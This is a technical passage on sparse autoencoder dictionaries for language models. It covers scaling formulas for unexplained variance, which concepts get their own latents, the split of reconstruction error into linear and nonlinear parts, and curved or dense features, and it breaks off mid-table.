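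A dictionary can also explain 80% of the variance without capturing 80% of what the model learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) compared dictionaries for a trained and an untrained Pythia-70M and found that both explained about the same share of the variance, which agrees with the earlier comparison by Lan and colleagues. A likely reason is that an untrained network's activations still depend on the current token. A dictionary can therefore explain much of the variance by learning the activations that common tokens produce.

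### Whether larger dictionaries would close the gap

The simplest remedy for unexplained variance would be a larger dictionary. To predict how much this would help, Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

Here n is the number of latents, k is the number active at a time, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), measured on rescaled activations. The fitted constants are α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. Inserting them and simplifying gives

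L(n, k) = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085)

The first term is the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows. Its exponent contains ln k, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active at once. The second term does not contain n, so adding latents leaves it unchanged, but it falls by about 6% each time k doubles.

For k = 128, the formula becomes 2.14 × n^(−0.22) + 0.177. Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by 14%, and halving it takes about 23 times as many latents. The next table shows the formula's predictions for several sizes.

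| Latents | Unexplained, k = 32 | Unexplained, k = 128 | Share of the k = 128 error in the constant term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% | 53% |
| 1,048,576 | 36% | 28% | 64% |
| 16,777,216 | 30% | 23% | 76% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% | 100% |

At 16.8 million latents and k = 128, about three-quarters of the remaining error comes from the formula's constant term. If the formula holds, even a dictionary of unlimited size would leave 18% of the variance unexplained.

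Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, but including one improved the fit substantially. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features. In the extreme case, this would be unstructured noise, which has no recurring directions for a dictionary to learn. Adding latents would reduce the error from this noise so slowly that the error would look constant.

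#### How far to trust the constant

The constant is best understood as a floor for dictionaries of realistic size. It cannot hold at every size because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, since it would have a latent pointing in every possible direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the model, and nobody could build a useful approximation to it. If activations were spread evenly over just 100 dimensions, getting the error below 5% with one active latent would take more than 10⁶⁰ latents.

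It is harder to establish whether the floor is really flat. A power law with no constant term that matched the formula's k = 128 predictions at 131,072 and 16.8 million latents would give 29% unexplained variance at one million, compared with 28% from the formula. At about a billion latents, the power law would give 17% and the formula 20%, and only the power law would keep falling toward zero. Measurements therefore have to be quite precise to tell the curves apart within the range that Gao and colleagues tested. They describe their trends as clean, but the main text gives the fitted constants without uncertainty ranges.

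The formula also describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens this required grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. A dictionary a thousand times larger would therefore need about 90 times as many tokens, or about a tenth as many per latent. Gao and colleagues note that this pattern must break down at some size, since each latent would eventually receive almost no training signal.

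Engels and colleagues found some support in a second model, Gemma 2 9B, where they fitted a power law with a constant to layer 20 dictionaries, all with an L0 of about 60. These JumpReLU dictionaries came from a different research group, so the bend in the curve is not specific to GPT-4 or TopK. Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part that a linear map of the activation predicts and a nonlinear part, which stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew.

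Some variance could remain unexplained even if researchers knew every variable a network represents. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) studies a transformer trained on artificial sentences generated from a tree of 63 known variables. It approximates each activation as a sum of 63 vectors, one per variable, each depending only on that variable's value. The best such sum leaves at most about 2% of the variance unexplained in layer 1, but about 40% at some positions in layer 3. The remainder in layer 3 depends on several variables jointly. A sparse autoencoder could still reduce it by learning latents for combinations of values, but even two variables with 32 values each have up to 1,024 combinations.

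Features too rare for even the largest dictionary tested to capture could also contribute to the constant, because they add the same amount to the error at every dictionary size. In the earlier example, a billion features that each appear once in a billion tokens would account for 5 percentage points of this apparent floor. The scaling law is good evidence that dictionaries ten times larger would still have most of the current error, but it cannot determine how much of that error comes from rare features.

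### Which concepts have a latent of their own

Researchers can look for missing features more directly by choosing concepts that a model can use and checking whether the dictionary has a latent for each. Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs and name many streets in some of them. Their largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

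Part of the problem was that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents activated at all in a sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionary's effective size was therefore about a third of its nominal size.

Templeton and colleagues then tested how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a latent. They used four categories in which most concepts have an unambiguous name: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they estimated how often it appeared in the training data and checked whether each of the three dictionaries had a latent specific to it.

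Common concepts almost always had their own latent, very rare concepts almost never did, and larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. Concepts had an even chance of having their own latent at a similar frequency across categories, slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. The curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries when each frequency was multiplied by the number of latents in use.

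We would expect roughly this if a dictionary learns the most common concepts first and concepts, like words, follow Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to rank. In English, the word at rank r makes up very roughly 0.1/r of all words. If concepts had a similar distribution, the rarest concept in a dictionary of n latents would have a frequency somewhat below 1/n.

Templeton and colleagues infer that finding a latent for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with around a billion latents in use. This puts a number on Olah's concern about coffee shops. But they are extrapolating by a factor of nearly 100 beyond their largest dictionary, and the agreement between three dictionaries for one layer of one model is limited evidence for the estimate.

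#### Coverage in newer dictionaries

If the same relation holds for other models, the newer open dictionaries cover much less than the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million latents, so a concept would need about one mention in a million tokens to have an even chance of having a latent. For the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, with 65,536 latents, it would need about one in 66,000. Many cities and public figures are presumably rarer than that in ordinary text. These numbers are rough estimates, since the relation may depend on the model, the layer and the kind of text.

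The amount of training data also limits which features a dictionary can learn. According to Alibaba Cloud, the Qwen Team trained its dictionaries on 0.5 billion tokens. A feature found on one token in ten million would appear about 50 times in this sample, and one found on one token in a billion would probably not appear at all. Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens, in which the same features would appear about 4,000 and 40 times.

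Gao and colleagues also measured coverage with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, each based on a feature they expected a good dictionary to contain, such as a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each latent separately and recorded how well the best one did. On GPT-2, dictionaries with more latents generally did better, while increasing the number of active latents helped at first and then hurt. The test takes little compute, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Broad properties such as language are also common, so the test is a poor measure of how well dictionaries capture rare features.

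More than a year after the Claude 3 Sonnet study, McDougall and colleagues still listed it as an open problem to measure how much dictionaries miss and how much this matters in practice.

#### What a missing latent means

A model may be able to name a borough without having a separate feature for it at the layer under study. The information might be spread over several features or appear only in a later layer. The 60% figure therefore measures the share of familiar concepts that have a dedicated latent, which could understate the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains.

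A reconstruction can also preserve information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that several related latents can together identify a specific concept. For instance, latents for London, local government and the banks of the Thames might narrow the possibilities to a few boroughs.

A missing feature also adds less to the unexplained variance when the dictionary has a related latent. Suppose the direction for one borough has a cosine of 0.9 with a latent for London districts in general. That latent can reproduce 0.9², or 81%, of the squared length of the borough's contribution to the activation. If the contribution was 5% of the activation's squared length, leaving out the borough adds only about 1% of that squared length to the error on tokens that mention it. But the lost part distinguishes this borough from the others, so the reconstruction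 may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

A more informative test would train one classifier to identify boroughs from the original activations and another to do so from the reconstructions. If both did equally well, the dictionary would have kept the information despite lacking the latents. If only the first succeeded, the missing information would have to be in the reconstruction error.

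## The predictable and unpredictable parts of the reconstruction error

A reconstruction error is a vector, like an activation, so researchers can study it directly. Engels and colleagues tested how much of this vector a linear formula could predict from the activation, and found that it could predict about half for many dictionaries. As dictionaries grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers of two models. If that pattern continues, larger dictionaries will not remove the unpredictable part.

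### Three regressions

Engels and colleagues used 329 dictionaries from two public collections, Gemma Scope (for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000.

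If e is the reconstruction error x − x̂, the regressions are

|e|² ≈ a · x

e ≈ Bx

|e₂|² ≈ c|e₁|²

apart from constant offsets. The vector a estimates the error's squared length from the activation, and the matrix B estimates the whole error vector. The number c scales up or down the squared error of a small dictionary to estimate that of a larger one on the same token. The score, R², is the share of the variance in a quantity that the regression predicts.

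| Quantity predicted | Predicted from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the error | Activation | 70–95% for most dictionaries |
| Error vector | Activation | 15–72% |
| Squared error of a larger dictionary | Squared error of a smaller one | High, but lower for pairs that differ more in size |

A high score for length means that the tokens the dictionary will reconstruct badly can be predicted from the activation. The score was lower in the first few layers and the last few. On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's length much better than the activation's own length, the number of active latents or the model's prediction loss did. Token identity was a better predictor only in the first few layers. Long activations and unusual words therefore do not explain most of the result.

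Missing features could explain why a linear formula can predict the squared length of the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions, one with strength 3 whenever it is present and the other with strength 1. The squared length of the error is 9 if only the first feature is present, 1 if only the second is, and 10 if both are. Three times the first feature's strength plus the second's strength gives exactly these values. The formula is only approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap.

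In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, so researchers could use a small dictionary to predict where a large one will fail. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with many sparsely active heads instead of reconstructing its output. Lorsa also seems to have large errors on the same tokens as sparse autoencoders. On about 10,000 tokens, the sizes of the two methods' errors on the same layers were correlated.

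The R² values may be a little high for text in general, because the training and test activations came from the same 300 texts.

### What a predictable error means

Two artificial cases help in interpreting an R² for the error vector. In both, the dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained.

In the first case, activations have ten independent entries with equal variance. The dictionary reproduces eight of them perfectly and omits the other two. The error consists of the two omitted entries, so a matrix that keeps those entries and sets the rest to zero predicts it exactly, giving an R² of 1.

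In the second case, every activation is a signal plus independent noise, x = s + n, and the dictionary reproduces the signal perfectly, so its error is the noise. The noise variance is spread over the directions in the same proportions as the signal variance, so noise supplies 20% of the variance in every direction. The best linear guess for the noise is then 0.2x. The variance of this guess is 0.2² = 0.04 of the activation's variance, and the variance of the noise is 0.2 of it, so R² is 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. For any share of noise f, R² is f² ÷ f = f, which is the FVU.

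| Case | FVU | R² for the error | Predictable part | Unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored directions | 0.20 | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.20 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Half predictable | 0.20 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The natural benchmark for R² is therefore the FVU, not zero. At an FVU of 0.20, an R² of 50% means the error is concentrated in certain directions, but an R² of 15% is no higher than noise would produce. Engels and colleagues found that R² fell as dictionaries became wider or used more active latents. Since the FVU also falls, R² would decline somewhat even if the errors were noise.

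The error can be predictable even when no features are missing. In the earlier example of a dictionary that sets every strength 30% too low, the error is 0.3x (for activations with a mean of zero), and R² is 1. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, but Engels and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.5 between them. Independent noise would also give a cosine near 1. Ignored directions would give about √0.2, or 0.45, at an FVU of 0.20. This is much closer to the measured value, although a mixture of causes could also produce that value.

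### How the two parts change with dictionary size

Engels and colleagues call the predictable part, Bx, the *linear error* and the remainder, e − Bx, the *nonlinear error*. The nonlinear FVU is the fraction of variance that remains unexplained after adding the linear error back to the reconstruction. For a dictionary with an FVU of 0.20 and an R² of 50%, the nonlinear FVU is about 0.20 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.10. The product is approximate because they average R² equally over the entries of the activation, while entries with more variance contribute more to the FVU.

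In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew at a fixed L0, while the linear error shrank. For example, if the nonlinear FVU stays at 0.10 while the total falls from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.15, the predictable share of the error falls from 67% to 50% to 33%. A plot of 100 individual tokens showed the same pattern, so the average does not seem to be constant just because large changes cancel out.

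In four other layers, however (5 and 19 of the smaller model, 9 and 31 of the larger one), nonlinear error fell somewhat with width. Gemma Scope has fewer dictionaries for these layers, so the trend is uncertain. Nonlinear error also fell when more latents were active.

#### A model of the error

Engels and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing the error into three parts:

- missing features, which a larger dictionary could learn;
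- a dense part of the activation, which is not a sum of a few directions;
- introduced error, which comes from the autoencoder's own mistakes, such as wrong strengths.

If the missing features and the dense part are perpendicular to everything the dictionary has learned, the linear map can recover both exactly, as it can with ignored directions, and the nonlinear error consists only of introduced error. A larger dictionary has fewer missing features, so the linear error shrinks, but some would remain even in very large dictionaries because of the dense part. This is consistent with the plot that extrapolates the measurements, where the total error levels off above the nonlinear error.

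Engels and colleagues tested whether the regression can separate these parts by using a real dictionary's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known latents, as artificial activations. They then hid some latents, added noise to the activations to imitate the dense part, and added noise to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and the nonlinear error correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the reconstructions. The cross-correlations were only 0.14 and 0.10. The method therefore works if a model's missing features are arranged much like the latents that dictionaries have already found.

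### Whether the two parts differ

The regression would split almost any error into a linear and a nonlinear part, so the split is useful only if the parts behave differently. Engels and colleagues compared the two parts in several ways.

They first tried to predict the squared length of each part from the activation. The predictions were notably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. A sum of missing features should have a predictable length, as in the example with strengths 3 and 1, so this is evidence that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

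They also trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part of the error, linear and nonlinear, from a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60. They chose this dictionary because the two parts of its error were about equally large. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. Automatic descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new autoencoder also predicted the latents' activations about 5 percentage points more accurately for linear error.

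These differences are small, and neither shows that linear error consists of missing features. Linear error is a linear function of the activation, so it can contain features that the original dictionary already has. In the noise case it is exactly 0.2x, so a dictionary trained on it would find the same features as one trained on the activations. Some of the interpretable latents in the linear error may therefore match latents in the original dictionary. Comparing the two sets would show how many are new.

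The last test measured how each part of the error affects the model's predictions. Replacing activations with their reconstruction raises prediction loss, so Engels and colleagues added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and recorded how much of the rise this reversed. Each part reversed an amount roughly in proportion to its size, with linear error perhaps contributing slightly more. Nonlinear error therefore also affects the model's predictions.

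Together, the tests suggest that the predictable and unpredictable parts differ in composition, but only by degree. They still differ most clearly in how they respond to larger dictionaries.

### Attempts to reduce nonlinear error

#### Stronger encoders

A sparse autoencoder's simple encoder might choose the wrong latents, or give them the wrong strengths, even when the dictionary contains the right directions. Those mistakes could appear as nonlinear error.

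Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionaries' directions and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit. For each activation, this algorithm picks latents one at a time, according to how well they fit what is still unexplained, and readjusts their strengths as it goes. With the same number of latents as the original encoder, gradient pursuit lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear FVU.

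This is good evidence that the encoder does not cause most of the nonlinear error in these dictionaries. It is weaker evidence about dictionaries in general, because training had adapted the directions to the simple encoder. A dictionary trained with a stronger encoder from the start might learn different directions and leave less nonlinear error.

Newer designs make that experiment possible. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoders are too weak and uses one that revises its choice of latents over five steps. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, 2026) replaces fixed rules such as TopK with a trainable function that adds only 20 parameters to an existing autoencoder, and reports better reconstruction at the same L0. A lower total error could come entirely from the linear part, as it nearly did with gradient pursuit, so researchers would need to split the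 error into linear and nonlinear parts for these designs too before concluding that they reduce nonlinear error.

#### Changes to the decoder

The decoder may be a more promising target, since it can only add latents' directions. *PolySAE* (2026) includes extra terms for latents that are active at the same time. Its motivating example is Starbucks, which might need a direction other than the sum of those for "coffee" and "star". If such interactions produce much of the nonlinear error, the extra terms should reduce that error without more active latents.

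Engels and colleagues suggested another change, adding a narrow channel that carries a few directions past the sparse autoencoder without any sparsity limit. This would target linear error by carrying directions that the dictionary mostly fails to learn. The channel has to be narrow because a wide enough one could copy the whole activation.

Delisle and Tan built a version with a single direction. They removed the highest-variance direction from each activation, trained the dictionary on the rest, and added the direction back to the reconstruction. With 64 active latents, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models they tested. Ordinary dictionaries had left 12% to 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, so a large error remained in most cases. Ordinary dictionaries already reproduce the dominant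 direction almost perfectly, but they use several latents to do so. Handling the direction separately makes those latents available for other properties, which would explain the gain on Qwen.

#### Dictionaries for neighboring components

A layer's residual stream is the sum of the stream before the layer and the outputs of the layer's attention block and MLP. A dictionary for one of these components might capture something that the dictionary for the sum misses, so Engels and colleagues tried to predict the nonlinear error at layer 20 of the 9B model from reconstructions of the components. Each reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error.

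The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but much of this may follow from the definition of nonlinear error, x − x̂ − Bx, which includes the reconstruction x̂. In the noise case with an FVU of 0.20, the reconstruction is the signal s, and the nonlinear error is n − 0.2(s + n), or 0.8n − 0.2s. The signal accounts for 20% of the variance of this error, even though the noise n is independent of the signal.

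The same effect may raise the figures for neighboring components, since the stream before the layer resembles the stream after it. Even without correcting for this effect, no single component explains more than 14% of the nonlinear error. The figures are still useful for tracing how information moves between layers, which is harder when each layer has unexplained error.

### From constant error to a limit on scaling

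Nonlinear error is part of the total error, so a larger dictionary cannot bring the total below it. If the nonlinear FVU at a given L0 stays at 0.10 whatever the number of latents, no dictionary with that L0 can explain more than 90% of the variance. This argument against relying on larger dictionaries assumes that nonlinear error stays constant as the number of latents grows, both within the range researchers have measured and beyond it. The argument does not depend on what the nonlinear error consists of, but its composition does affect whether the pattern is likely to continue.

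#### Whether nonlinear error is constant

Engels and colleagues examined six layers across a range of widths, and only two, both near the middle of their models, clearly support the claim. Larger dictionaries may help relatively little at these layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured total error for 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of the same two models. The rate at which error fell with width was high in the first layers, dropped to a low point in the middle and rose to another peak about five-sixths of the way through, where it was close to the rate Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4.

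Zaher and colleagues also fitted curves with a constant term at the only six layers with at least three usable widths, the same layers that Engels and colleagues examined. The constants were higher at layers where the activations lie on more strongly curved surfaces. But six layers is a small sample, and both studies used the same collection of dictionaries, so this is not an independent replication. Gemma Scope dictionaries with different numbers of latents also received different amounts of training. If the widest ones needed more training than they received, the curves would level off too early.

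In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) repeated the measurements with new autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, trained on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The new autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. Linear regressions also predicted less of their errors, both the lengths of the error vectors and the vectors themselves. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear.

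The nonlinear share of the error can rise even as the amount of nonlinear error falls. Suppose a general dictionary has an FVU of 0.30 and an R² of 50%, while a medical one has an FVU of 0.15 and an R² of 20%. The nonlinear share rises from 50% to 80%, but the nonlinear FVU falls from 0.15 to 0.12. In the noise case, we would also expect R² to fall somewhat whenever the FVU falls.

The medical results support the view that a dictionary with a narrower task can learn more of the linear structure. They don't show whether nonlinear error is constant at a fixed L0, because O'Neill and colleagues raised the target L0 from 20 to about 650 as the dictionaries grew.

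#### Whether the pattern continues

Nonlinear error, like the constant term in the formula for GPT-4, cannot stay the same at every dictionary size. The realistic claim is that it falls too slowly for the decrease to matter. Zaher and colleagues similarly describe an error that shrinks only slowly over the widths researchers can train, and they leave open what happens without a limit on width.

A very slow decline in nonlinear error would be hard to distinguish from a constant. If the error fell as n^(−0.02), where n is the number of latents, going from 16,000 latents to a million would reduce it from 0.100 to about 0.092. Halving it would take 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many latents. If it fell as n^(−0.1), it would drop by about a third over the same range, and the middle-layer measurements would probably have shown that.

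Theory suggests that the error should decline slowly in some cases. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe training as allocating latents among features. If a common feature has a curved shape, a dictionary can keep reducing its error by covering the shape with more latents, and this may lower the error more than learning rare features would. In one simulation with a single such feature, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only about 3 million features.

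Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real dictionaries behave this way. On artificial shapes whose points varied in their distance from the origin, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real features resemble these shapes, most new latents would go to rarer features instead.

#### Whether nonlinear error can hide missing features

The pattern would be more likely to continue if nonlinear error contained nothing that a larger dictionary could learn. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues report an experiment that casts doubt on that premise. They made artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 present at a time, and imitated a dictionary by leaving out some of the directions. Everything missing was an ordinary linear feature and there was no noise, so nonlinear error should have been zero. Instead, it rose and then fell as they left out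 more features.

The noise case explains this result. Random directions fill the whole space, so the missing features overlap with the known ones and have nearly the same spectrum. A linear map cannot tell them apart. If missing features supply a share f of the variance, the linear part is f² and the nonlinear part is f(1 − f):

| Variance from missing features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
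| 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 9% | 21% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |

The name "nonlinear error" is therefore misleading, because the error can consist entirely of linear features that the dictionary lacks. Engels and colleagues respond that random directions are known to be a poor substitute for language model features, and their more realistic test worked. But that test used latents that a dictionary had found, and features that no dictionary has found could be arranged differently.

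The measurements rule out one version of this explanation, in which the features that larger dictionaries learn are spread like random directions. In that case, nonlinear error would fall from 21% to 9% as those features' share of the variance fell from 30% to 10%. In the middle layers, nonlinear error hardly fell, so those features must have been mostly in the linear error.

Features too rare for any dictionary in the collection to learn are harder to rule out, because they contribute the same amount of error at every measured dictionary size. In the earlier example, a billion features that each appear once in a billion tokens supplied 5% of the variance. If their directions were spread over the whole space, nearly all of that 5% would count as nonlinear error. In principle, a dictionary far larger than any in the collection could learn them.

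Adding latents alone is therefore unlikely to remove the error in the middle layers, whether it comes from rare features or from something no dictionary can learn. Allowing more latents to be active at once does reduce nonlinear error, but researchers then have more latents to interpret for each token.

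## What the nonlinear error may consist of

Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew and fell with a higher L0. Rare features are one possible source of this error. It could also come from structure that a sum of a few fixed directions describes badly, such as curved features, signals present on almost every token, or interactions between features. These possible sources differ in how the error should change with more latents and a higher L0, and in how much of the error should be linearly predictable from the activation.

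### Curved features

Some features need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. A city's location, for example, is reducible if its latitude and longitude vary independently.

In a search for irreducible features, the latents of GPT-2 dictionaries were grouped into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, and activations were rebuilt from one cluster at a time. In three clusters, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, these items lay in order around a circle. The clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility.

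Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles. On 49 weekday problems such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer toward the other day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, so a circle's presence doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

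#### The error from a simple circle

Suppose that activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that a dictionary has n evenly spaced latents of which only one can be active. An activation at an angle θ from the nearest latent has a squared error of sin²θ. Averaged around the circle, this is

½ − (n/4π) × sin(2π/n)

The variance is 1, so this is also the FVU. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of the error is a fixed fraction of the activation. R² equals the FVU, as it does for independent noise.

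| Latents | Mean squared error | Share a linear map predicts | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 18% | 0.149 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 5% | 0.047 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 1.3% | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.003 |

A circle therefore produces error that is almost entirely nonlinear. A second active latent would remove this error, which fits the effect of a higher L0. But the error from a circle falls to about a quarter each time the number of latents doubles, so simple circles cannot explain an error that stays constant as latents are added.

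#### Shapes with more dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit for features with more dimensions. If a feature has d dimensions and length t, and its values fill at least a small patch of directions, then rebuilding all of them to within a distance ε takes at least

C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents. Here k is the number of active latents, which must be smaller than d, and C does not depend on ε. The next table shows how much this minimum grows when ε halves, which cuts the squared error to a quarter.

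| Dimensions | Active latents | Growth in the minimum number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 4 | 1 | 8 times |
| 8 | 1 | 128 times |
| 8 | 2 | 8 times |
| 8 | 4 | 2 times |

With eight active latents, a dictionary can rebuild the eight-dimensional feature exactly, and it needs only eight directions to do so.

When only one latent is active, evenly spread latents reduce the error at close to the limiting rate. If the number of latents for a feature grew 64-fold, in proportion to a dictionary growing from 16,000 latents to a million, the squared error would fall by about 70% for an eight-dimensional sphere and 35% for a 20-dimensional one. The total error would fall noticeably, but its nonlinear part might not.

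For example, suppose that high-dimensional spheres in separate subspaces hold 40% of the variance and that the dictionary reproduces everything else perfectly. If it leaves a fraction f of the spheres' variance unexplained, the linear error is 0.4f² and the nonlinear error is 0.4f(1 − f):

| Spheres' variance unexplained | Total FVU | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.144 | 0.096 |
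| 50% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.096 |

The total falls by a third while the nonlinear error barely changes, as in the middle layers. For 20-dimensional spheres with one active latent each, moving from the first row to the last takes roughly 50 times as many latents. The nonlinear error would eventually drop, reaching 0.064 when 20% of the spheres' variance is unexplained. High-dimensional shapes could therefore explain the measurements over the range of dictionary sizes that researchers have tested.

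#### Whether real features have such shapes

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss fell only as about n^(−0.05), where n is the number of latents, so a 64-fold increase in n lowers the loss by about 19%. This loss includes the sparsity penalty, and they did not hold L0 fixed, so the 19% does not directly measure a reduction in nonlinear error.

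When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction along each axis and one for the negative. The circles for days and months vary in this way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe them as closer to a cone, because the radius changes with the feature's intensity. Covering the shape of a real feature with many latents may therefore do little to reduce a dictionary's loss.

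Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of such covering in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the two layers where nonlinear error is roughly constant. If many latents covered a shape with few dimensions, neighboring latents would point in nearly the same direction. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbor, but in the one dictionary where they checked activations, those neighbors never activated across a sample of more than 250 million tokens. This is good evidence against dense covering of circles but weaker evidence about shapes with more dimensions, because 1,000 latents scattered over an eight-dimensional sphere would typically have a nearest-neighbor cosine of only about 0.9.

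Even the weekday circle may not be a continuous shape. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven weekday representations in Llama 3.1 8B and moved activations along it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Later layers were also least sensitive to small changes in the activations at the seven points representing the days.

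The researchers then looked for inputs whose activations lie between two days. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day toward its neighbors. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts for clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between adjacent days, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation along the curve barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it in a direction off the curve changed the prediction by one to two hours. In web text, too, activations clustered at the seven days.

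If the weekdays are seven separate states, seven latents, one active at a time, can represent them with little error. The circle calculation then overstates the problem for this feature. Other features, such as color, could still be continuous.

### Dense signals

A signal present on most tokens conflicts with the assumption of sparsity. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They first tested whether training creates these latents by accident. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new dictionary on what was left. This dictionary had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

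Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a signal that can take either sign.

Sun and colleagues identified several functions of dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". In the last layers, some latents raise or lower the scores of all possible next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and others affect how uncertain the model's prediction is. A group in the middle layers seems to track which of a text's topics is current. When the researchers strengthened one latent of a pair, the model's continuation often moved toward the topic that latent had marked in the text. The same latent marked different topics in other texts.

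These categories cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

#### Why a sparsity limit handles them badly

Each pair of latents for a dense signal takes up one active latent on almost every token. If a layer carried 100 independent dense signals, a dictionary with an L0 of 60 could not represent all of them, even if it represented nothing else.

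If the dictionary ignores some dense signals altogether, they add only linear error, like the ignored directions in the earlier example. But a dictionary can also divide its active latents among the signals differently on each token. Suppose that two perpendicular directions carry independent, bell-shaped signals of equal variance, and that one active latent is available for both:

| What the dictionary represents | FVU | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
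|---|---|---|---|
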